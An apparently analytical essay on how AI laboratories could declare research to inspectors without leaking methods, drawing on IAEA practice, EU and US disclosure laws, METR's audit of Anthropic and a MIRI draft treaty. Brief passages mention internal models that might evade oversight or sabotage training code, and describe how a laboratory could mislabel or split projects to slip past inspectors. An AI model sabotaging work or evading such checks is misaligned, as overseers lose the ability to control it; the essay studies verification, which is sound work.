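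According to a physicist who worked on France's hydrogen bomb, a colleague proposed the right design in the spring of 1967, but it was one of several suggestions and the leadership didn't pursue it. That September a British scientist told the French which suggestion was correct, and France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The British hint may have contained hardly any physics that the French didn't already have, but it was valuable because it confirmed which design was right.

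All these countries had fission bombs and large weapons laboratories, so they could act on the idea once they had it. A state without them could not have used the secret sentence even if it had read it in 1951. Leading AI laboratories are in the same position as the nuclear powers, since each already has the chips, staff and AI agents to try out whatever it learns about another laboratory.

Centrifuges are different because their principle has never been much of a secret. Scientists proposed using them to separate isotopes soon after the First World War. The difficulty is in making a thin rotor that survives at enormous speed, and then making thousands of them. Having drawings of the P-2 centrifuge didn't solve that problem for Iran's contractor. The IAEA's model entries can therefore name the approach safely, but they are a good example for AI only where the difficulty is also in the execution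 rather than the idea.

### What a statement of purpose protects

Some AI research resembles centrifuge development in that it requires solving a long series of small problems. Examples are keeping a training run going across tens of thousands of chips and writing very fast code for a particular chip. A laboratory could declare the purpose of such work, and usually the approach, without helping a rival much.

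A statement of purpose would also protect most research on efficiency, including work that depends on a single idea. "Reduce the compute needed to train language models" is a goal every developer shares, and it would give a rival no more information than Prime Intellect's agents had when they started. Strong agents may still rediscover the method, but not because of the declaration. Declaring the approach requires much more care. For an optimiser like Muon, a description of the approach still leaves many methods to try, but for some of the algorithms that Zhao, Luo and colleagues tested, it gave away nearly the whole method.

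Stating only the purpose of research offers less protection when the question is itself the discovery. If DeepMind had declared in 2021 that it was checking whether developers trained their models on too little text, it would have disclosed no result, but any large laboratory could have run the same comparison and found Chinchilla scaling for itself. A safe entry would have stated the broader purpose of getting a better model from the same amount of computing.

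Leaving the know-how out of a description protects a laboratory least when its rivals don't yet believe the goal is achievable. Before September 2024, competitors would have learned where to look from a line about models that give better answers the longer they think, even if it didn't mention reinforcement learning. For a laboratory in the position of the French in 1967, who were still trying to design a hydrogen bomb, the words "objective met" could be the most valuable part of a rival's progress report.

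## How existing AI rules and audits ask for summaries and protect secrets

The main AI disclosure laws in Europe and the United States require companies to describe the models they sell and the dangers of the models they use, but not to declare their research. A description of a model can include the methods behind it, and lawmakers have mostly protected those methods by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The fullest outside account of AI research came from an audit that no law required.

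### Europe's long and short descriptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the European market has had to keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission. The documentation starts with a "general description". The Additional Protocol uses the same phrase, but the Act's description includes the model's architecture and number of parameters. The documentation must also cover the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and the data, compute and energy used.

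A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns this list into a form. It recommends about 20 words on the architecture and about 400 on the training process. The sample answer on training names the optimiser (Adam, which is older than Muon), the two stages of training and the number of passes over the data. If the inventors of Muon had filled in the form the same way, they would have disclosed their approach and quite possibly their central idea, since either fits easily into 400 words.

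The Act protects such an idea by limiting who can read it. A company hands over the documentation only when an authority asks, the authority may request only what it strictly needs, and its staff must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version without the training methods or design choices. Under the code, regulators get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while companies building on the model get only a range.

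The company also publishes a separate summary of the content it used for training, using a template the Commission released in July 2025. For text, it selects one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It names the large public datasets it used and the programs that collected web pages for it, and gives the period of collection. It also lists the top 10 per cent of the web domains it copied, ranked by amount of content, though smaller companies may list fewer. If it licensed data commercially from copyright holders, it must say so, but it doesn't have to disclose what each licence covered.

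According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights while companies keep their trade secrets. A newspaper can check whether a company copied its site by comparing the domains and dates in the summary with its own server records. It doesn't need to know how the company filtered the pages or in what proportions it mixed them. The template doesn't require companies to disclose those details, which would be useful to a rival.

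IAEA inspectors use declarations in the same way. But the size ranges can make a summary too vague. Companies training leading models will probably all tick the top range for text. Broad ranges might have helped inspectors judge the scale of Iran's centrifuge work, but only if they had separated a handful of rotors from thousands.

The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template, but under the preamble it is not expected to check the training data work by work. Its powers over the technical documentation are stronger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand further information, run its own evaluation of a model and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

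These duties apply to models that reach the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, so a company need not document a method that it abandoned or is saving for its next model. One duty can begin earlier. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and it may learn this while still planning the run. The notice concerns the amount of compute, so the company can give it without describing any new method.

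### Internal models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering research because it also applies to models that a company uses only internally. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

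In a third, confidential document, the company summarises for California's Office of Emergency Services any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It sends this summary every three months, unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The state exempts these summaries from its public records law.

If an internal model is doing AI research, the summary could mention it, but the company has to report on the danger and doesn't have to disclose what the model has discovered or which methods are being tested. A company could truthfully summarize a long assessment as "We assessed whether the model could sabotage our training code and found the risk low." That would reveal no method, but it would also give the office little to compare with other evidence. The law sets no minimum level of detail and provides no inspectors. The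 attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Because the law protects employees who report serious dangers, an employee may be the most likely person to expose a misleading summary.

SB 53 has more exact rules for secrets in the published documents. A company may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for it allows, since even a label can sometimes give away a secret. It must also keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly why, and an investigator can later look for the original.

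New York's legislature took a different approach in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. Companies would publish their safety protocols with redactions, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee it. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, the act is about the risks of very large models, so a laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train them would not have to report the method until it affected one of those risks.

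### The notices the Commerce Department proposed

The nearest thing to a national AI research declaration was a proposed US rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed requiring companies to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. The rule would also have covered very large computing clusters.

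The notice could have been brief. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. They would have covered its current and planned work on such models, who owned and held the model weights (the parameters learned in training), its security measures, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. If an answer was unclear, the bureau could have asked again and expected a reply within seven days.

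The proposed procedure resembles the IAEA's, in which a short declaration can be followed by a request for clarification, but the bureau would have sent questions to every company that filed a notice, even if nothing in the notice was puzzling. The bureau would therefore have depended less on other evidence to compare with the notice, but it would also have collected more secrets. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, restricts the release of information that companies supply in confidence.

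The proposal would still have missed much algorithmic research. For example, it would not have required a notice for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which yielded a highly valuable finding. The model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/170 of the bureau's threshold.

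The bureau took comments until October 2024, including METR's suggestions on security and testing. The proposal was based on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct.

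### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These rules mostly don't address how fast a company's research is moving or why, but METR investigated this question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

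Anthropic gave METR access to information well beyond anything in a research declaration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of this information, which includes measurements from both main stages of training, the compute spent in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

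METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also thought AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed the company to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and might help its competitors speed up.

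METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. This is strong evidence that general descriptions of AI research can be difficult to write, because METR was only trying to tell readers what kind of evidence was missing, not to explain a method. An inspector who withholds a centrifuge's dimensions rarely has this problem, because the phrase "the dimensions of the rotor" doesn't reveal them.

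### What a reader can check

The published evidence centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

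Readers can therefore see how much the number depends on METR's assumptions. They can also see why access mattered. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that capability jumped once and then improved at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but those scores come from Anthropic.

Readers can see less of the reasoning behind the other main findings. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public text omits METR's reasons for attributing the continued acceleration mainly to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

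| What METR concluded | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | The AECI trend and how it changes under other assumptions | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, and other signs of acceleration |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | The estimate of about 80 per cent and METR's stated uncertainty | The main reasons for the estimate |
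| No clear bottleneck rules out further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis behind it |

METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). States that read the IAEA's annual conclusions are in a similar position, since those also come without the evidence on individual countries. But the IAEA has decades of experience counting nuclear material, while METR was estimating something there is no agreed way to measure. METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. A second evaluator with the same data might have reached a noticeably different figure.

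Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, had already objected to this kind of reliance in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Her argument is weaker for narrow factual claims, such as the number of chips in a training run, which an auditor can check without much interpretation, but it applies fully to claims about what caused a research speed-up.

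### What the headline figure gives away

Even without the redacted evidence, an outsider can use the conclusion that the pace of progress has doubled to estimate how much faster methods are improving. Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows with both training compute and better methods. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate. Cotra estimates that they are improving at two to three times the old rate.

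New methods need researchers' labour as well as compute for experiments. If both matter equally, the output of new methods rises with the square root of labour, so for output to have grown two to three times, labour must have grown roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff put their speed-up at about twelve times. The polls support her estimate less than the close match suggests, since METR regarded them as very loose evidence and the calculation depends on a simple model of research.

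A rival that follows this reasoning learns that AI assistance has worked very well at Anthropic, but not which tasks Anthropic gives to its models, how it divides compute among experiments or which new methods came out of them. This is the "objective met" kind of hint, and it would most help a laboratory that doubted whether such automation worked. Anthropic's main competitors already use AI agents in their own research, so they probably gained little from it.

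The redacted details could be worth far more, as the company argued. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible, because agents are good at using other people's ideas. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it alone decided what to remove. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether redacting less would have protected the same secrets.

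METR's other assessments suggest that the subject affected how much was redacted. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions, but the company redacted nothing. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot on similar risks with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI left out no information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted the omission. Jurkovic and her colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Still, a company can describe how a model misbehaves without explaining how it built the model, while it is harder to explain why research is going faster without describing the research.

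### A summary that stopped short of two

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal writing. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic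 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Adding "just" to the public sentence, or giving a range, would not have disclosed any research method. The August summary left out useful information that did not need protection, and outsiders learned this only because someone had read both versions. Designers of an AI declaration could have an auditor compare the short text with the internal records behind it.

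An auditor can also catch simpler faults this way. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on evidence that had appeared since the report, and it found the report's own evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. Anthropic's report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An audit of a company's conclusion may therefore not cover whether the company was right to withhold evidence.

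### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

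Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant pledge as a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording doesn't specify whether an auditor should examine research in progress or only finished models, what the auditor may see, or who decides what it may publish. Anthropic answered these questions for itself. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoning and conclusions. Another signatory could offer an auditor much less and still claim to have kept the promise.

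Spies might also target an auditor with deep access because it holds several companies' secrets at once. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

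The Additional Protocol balances the two sides' powers better than Anthropic's arrangement does, because even under managed access a state may not deny the IAEA credible assurance. METR saw enough to form its own view, but nobody could require that its readers see enough to form theirs. If Anthropic removed the evidence for a finding, METR could only tell readers that it was missing. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report, which would be closer to the European solution, where an official reader gets the detail and the public gets a summary.

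## What an AI research declaration could say at each level of detail

METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. A treaty could give governments a right to such information, but most published proposals for AI treaties are about chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the checks in eight proposals into categories. Seven proposals include on-site inspections, five would require owners of compute to report how they use it, and two would track where AI researchers work. None of the categories covers descriptions of research projects. However, the review includes only agreements that rely on controlling hardware, so other kinds of proposal may go further.

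### Restricted research in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted some of the most detailed rules on research. It warns that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

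Because a limit on training weakens as methods improve, Article VIII would also restrict research. It covers better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. It also covers training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A technical body would classify this research as banned or controlled. Governments would have to prevent banned research. They would monitor controlled research and make it available to the technical body for review.

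The draft has no equivalent of the IAEA's form, and "available for review" could mean a paragraph or the entire code. Most of the checking would rely on interviews and auditors. Officials from the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on similar ones, and the researcher's own government could supervise. The two countries would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The results would go to the treaty's Executive Council in reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

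Scher and colleagues think interviewing researchers is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But an interviewer who knows enough to recognise restricted research will also recognise any valuable know-how that the researchers reveal.

An appendix comes closer to a general declaration. It sketches how the two countries might build up to the full treaty. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential disclosures every year about their most consequential AI systems. The disclosures would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the countries' data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. The team calls this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. It is still a useful precedent, because people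 who want very strict controls on AI thought an early exchange could leave out the methods.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on compute. The team judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. The "research and development" that the report recommends is work on verification tools, not a duty to declare AI research.

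*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers research itself in more detail than earlier work and lists 28 possible ways to check restrictions on it. Organisations likely to do restricted work would declare themselves to the inspectors and might have to register their research plans in advance. They might also have to keep records for inspectors to request, and have employees from several divisions sign statements that no restricted research was under way.

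Scher ranks pre-registration only seventh of the twelve measures for declared organisations, far behind automated review of their code. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also deprive a dishonest laboratory of excuses, because if a project broke the rules, either the reviewers would have missed it or the laboratory would have avoided registering it.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026), examined how the two countries could turn their goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. An entry in a research declaration would have to be such a claim. American policy proposals still favour hardware measures, even when they respond to concerns about research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international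 coordination. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends, among other things, a fully verifiable data centre and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute independently.

### One project at four levels

None of these proposals includes a sample entry, so this section uses an invented one. Larkfield, a fictional AI company, has found a way to train language models with 30 per cent less compute.

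A language model passes every token of a text through a stack of layers. Larkfield's researchers noticed that many tokens hardly change in some of the layers. They gave half the layers a small selector that picks the 40 per cent of tokens that most need processing and lets the rest skip the layer. Those layers now do 60 per cent less computation, so the whole stack does 30 per cent less, not counting the small amount the selectors add. Researchers have published related methods, but this example assumes that nobody outside Larkfield has thought of this one.

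| Level of detail | Larkfield's entry | What an inspector could check | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose language models | Whether the team works on training language models at all | Almost nothing |
| Approach | Study model designs that do less work on some parts of a text than on others | Whether the experiments change the model's design in this way | Where to search, with many designs still to try |
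| Central idea | In half the layers, select the tokens that need processing and let the rest skip the layer | Whether the code does this, and whether a later model uses the same method | Enough to build and test a first version |
| Full recipe | The selector's design, the 40 per cent share, the code and all the settings | Whether the method really saves 30 per cent | Everything except practical skill |

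If Larkfield declared only the purpose, an inspector could object if the team were designing chips, but not if it were testing a new optimiser, since that is also research on efficiency. If Larkfield also declared the approach, the inspector could see that the optimiser didn't match the declaration, just as the words "molecular method" showed that Ruritania's electron gun didn't match. Declaring the approach does more harm to Larkfield than it did to Ruritania, because a rival with capable AI agents could try many designs of this type quickly.

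A declaration has to include the central idea of a method only if inspectors must be able to recognise the method later. The MIRI draft would let inspectors check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, and someone has to know what a new method is to notice that it isn't on the approved list. Declarations can leave the central idea out if the agreement only tracks how much research each country is doing.

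The full recipe would let inspectors repeat the experiment, but Larkfield could demonstrate the compute saving without handing over the recipe. Inspectors could watch the company train an old and a new model to the same test score and leave with only the two compute totals. They would have to check that the new model hadn't received better data or extra training beforehand.

None of the four entries mentions the 30 per cent saving, but Larkfield could add it to any of them. The figure is fairly harmless in an entry that gives only the purpose. If methods improve threefold a year, as the MIRI team assumes, a 30 per cent saving equals about four months of ordinary progress, and a rival would expect a leading laboratory to find something of that size. In an entry that also gives the approach, the figure shows that designs of this kind work, which could save a rival months of doubt.

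An inspector may need the 30 per cent figure to decide whether the project is legal. The MIRI draft restricts the research if it would "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, and 30 per cent probably isn't dramatic. In another version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article VIII is broader and covers any improvement to the efficiency of developing the most advanced models. Under that wording, an inspector could classify Larkfield's project from its purpose alone. A treaty with a simple, broad category could therefore require less detail than one with a narrow exception, although it would restrict much more research.

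### An entry without a method

Larkfield could also leave out the method and declare facts that an inspector can measure. Iran's centrifuge work showed that a figure for scale is useful, and an AI entry could include several such figures.

| Fact | Larkfield's entry | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The office, the data centre and the account that runs the experiments | A visit and the data centre's customer records |
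| Staff | 10 to 20 researchers | Payroll and interviews |
| Share of compute | 1 to 5 per cent of the company's research compute | Job records and electricity use |
| Largest experiment | 10²² to 10²³ operations | The number of chips used, and for how long |
| Purpose category | Training efficiency | Interviews and samples of code |
| Work done by AI agents | Agents run small experiments alone; a person approves larger ones | Permission settings and the agents' logs |

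The size of an experiment can be estimated from the number of chips used and how long they ran. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A thousand of them would reach 10²³ operations in about three days. If Larkfield's entry declares 10²³ operations but the records show that it used 5,000 chips for a month, the entry is wrong, whatever the method was.

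The declaration includes a line about agents because staff numbers may soon be a poor measure of how much research is being done. Fifteen people could direct thousands of agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research. One is a list of which actions AI systems may take without human approval and which need it. Another is how a company distributes its compute, since a shift towards running its own models internally could mean agents are doing more of the research. A third is the share of research spending that goes on compute instead of salaries and other costs.

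Each of these also has an innocent explanation. Spending on compute also rises when chips become more expensive, and a written permission list may not match practice if people approve everything without looking. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and warn that companies would collect most of the figures themselves and might understate automation if they feared government intervention.

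Measurable facts can still be sensitive. The team rates the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it shows a company's resources and how productively it uses them. It rates the number of researchers and the permission lists as moderately to highly sensitive. It rates gains in compute efficiency as only slightly to moderately sensitive, partly because a leading company may want to advertise them. By these ratings, Larkfield might prefer to announce its 30 per cent saving than to disclose how it allocates its chips. The ratings are for whole companies, and one project's figures, given in broad ranges, would reveal less. But a rival with every Larkfield row could add up the shares and work out the company's priorities.

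The team suggests that governments use confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. Combining the figures would hide Larkfield's from its competitors, but it would also leave an inspector with no individual entry to check.

The largest experiment is probably the most revealing line, because its size changes when a project succeeds. Suppose Larkfield reports a largest experiment of 10²⁰ operations one year and 10²⁴ the next. The company has evidently decided that the idea deserves a very expensive test, which both inspectors and rivals would want to know. Reporting in broad ranges would hide small changes but not a jump of that size, so Larkfield would also want a delay before it had to report. A one-year delay, like the one in the Additional Protocol, would protect the company well, but inspectors would learn about the jump too late.

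### Who receives the entry

Ruritania submits its declaration to the IAEA rather than to its rivals, whereas in a direct exchange a competitor would receive each of Larkfield's entries.

Suppose Larkfield expects to have its method to itself for a year. The expected loss of lead is

loss = *p* × *q* × *s*

where *p* is the chance that the rival sees the entry, *q* is the chance that it then finds the method sooner because of what it read, and *s* is the number of months this saves. In a direct exchange, *p* is 1. For an agency that keeps entries confidential, take a 5 per cent chance of a leak. All the figures in the table are invented.

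| Entry | *q* | *s* (months) | Loss in a direct exchange (months) | Loss through an agency (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2% | 3 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Measurable facts | 5% | 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Approach | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| Central idea | 80% | 9 | 7.2 | 0.36 |
| Full recipe | 95% | 11 | 10.5 | 0.52 |

Declaring through the agency instead of exchanging information directly makes every loss 20 times smaller. This hardly matters when declaring the purpose, because Larkfield loses only about two days even in a direct exchange. It matters more when declaring the approach, where the loss falls from six weeks to about two days. That reduction could decide whether a government agrees to declare its approach at all.

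But the wording still matters even if the agency is trustworthy. Sending the central idea through the agency does Larkfield six times as much expected harm as sending the purpose directly to its rival. The expected harm would be equal only if the agency's chance of a leak were below 1 per cent. Different guesses would change that threshold, but there is one whenever a detailed entry is much more useful to a rival than a vague one.

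The calculation leaves out two things a government would care about. First, an intruder who broke into the agency's files would probably take every entry at once, so the danger is a small chance of a very large loss. Second, Larkfield's government would also receive the rival's entries. If the two countries were equally advanced, each one's gains and losses might roughly cancel out. A country with a clear lead would give away more than it received, so it would have more reason to keep its entries vague.

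An intermediary international body helps only if it can keep information from the rivals. The body in the MIRI draft can't, because it must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from either. The confidentiality of the reports to the Executive Council therefore offers little protection between these two countries, and *p* in the calculation would be 1 for the reader Larkfield fears most.

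Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. Accepting this is more reasonable in a treaty that halts the race than in one that lets it continue, because a lead matters less when nobody may use it to build a more powerful model. A leaked method would still be dangerous if a country cheated or later left the treaty.

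The two versions of the draft also differ on who would do the checking. In the version discussed so far, the United States and China supply the interviewers and embedded auditors. In the version on the book's website, *Article IX* gives both jobs to an international agency. This could matter more to Larkfield than the wording of any entry, because a rival government's auditor working in Larkfield's offices could learn the central idea from casual conversation.

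Diplomacy on AI has been bilateral so far. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The announced purpose was to handle incidents and discuss risks and benefits, not to declare research. If the two governments used such a channel for research declarations, they would have no agency between them, and each would probably send at most a statement of purpose with a few broad figures.

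### When the label could mean anything

Such an entry is safe to send largely because it contains so little information. "Training efficiency" could describe most of an AI laboratory's work, and Larkfield could put a hundred projects under it in one row. If an inspector asked about any experiment, Larkfield would answer, perhaps truthfully, that it was meant to make training more efficient.

Negotiators could deal with part of this problem by agreeing on a list of narrower categories. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers a possible starting point. It sorts 36 innovations behind two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, into six groups: model design, the training process (including optimisers), data selection and preparation, more efficient ways to do each training step, rules for scaling up, and ways to spread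 training over many chips.

Larkfield would tick "design of the model". An inspector could then question an optimiser experiment in the same project. If promising ideas were spread evenly over the six groups, the tick would cut a rival's search to a sixth, which would help the rival, but much less than learning the approach itself. A fixed list also prevents accidental disclosures through wording, such as Westinghouse's description of its fuel for Ukraine, because the company doesn't write the text.

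The agreement would also need a rule on when a project gets its own row, such as when it uses more than 1 per cent of a laboratory's research compute. A laboratory might split a large project into small ones to stay below the limit, but the total for all its small projects would then look suspiciously high. Even with both rules, an inspector could learn little from a project's category about what the project might discover. The category would mainly be useful as a claim the inspector could check against the other facts in the row.

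### Where the research happens

An address is also less informative for AI than for centrifuges. Larkfield's researchers might work in one city while their experiments and AI agents run on rented chips in another country, so inspectors visiting the office would see just people at laptops.

The entry should therefore name the data centre and the customer account as well as the office. The company that rents out the chips has its own bills and records, which give the inspector a second source that Larkfield doesn't control. The inspector can also visit the data centre and check that it holds roughly the declared number of chips. But if the data centre is in a country outside the agreement, the inspector may have no right to enter.

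These checks can confirm a declared site but can't rule out hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centres had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

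Some important AI research needs only a few chips. According to Barnett, developers could have made about half of the 36 innovations with no more than eight H100s. The MIRI draft requires monitoring only for clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s. A laboratory could therefore do much valuable research on chips exempt from monitoring, and Scher considers clusters of eight effectively undetectable anyway. Small workshops that develop rotors pose a similar difficulty for nuclear inspectors, but producing enriched uranium for a bomb also requires a much larger plant.

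### Compute records as physical evidence

A dishonest company could declare its research under the wrong category. The MIRI draft permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, so Larkfield might declare its new design as part of a project on medical records. If an inspector found the selector in the code, the researchers could reply that hospitals need cheap models, and it would be very hard to prove that they had another purpose.

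Compute records are the best answer to this, because they don't depend on what anyone intended. Training takes chips, time and electricity, and inspectors can add these up much as the IAEA adds up nuclear material. Suppose Larkfield's data centre holds 20,000 H100s, and meters show that an average of 16,000 were in use over three months. The company's research entries account for 4,000 and its service to customers for 9,000. Inspectors can ask what the other 3,000 were doing without knowing anything about Larkfield's methods.

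They can also check whether the size fits the label. They could reasonably question a medical project that used 3,000 chips for three months if similar projects elsewhere needed 50. But these records expose a false size more easily than a false purpose. If Larkfield's project were small and honestly measured, the totals would balance even if the label were false.

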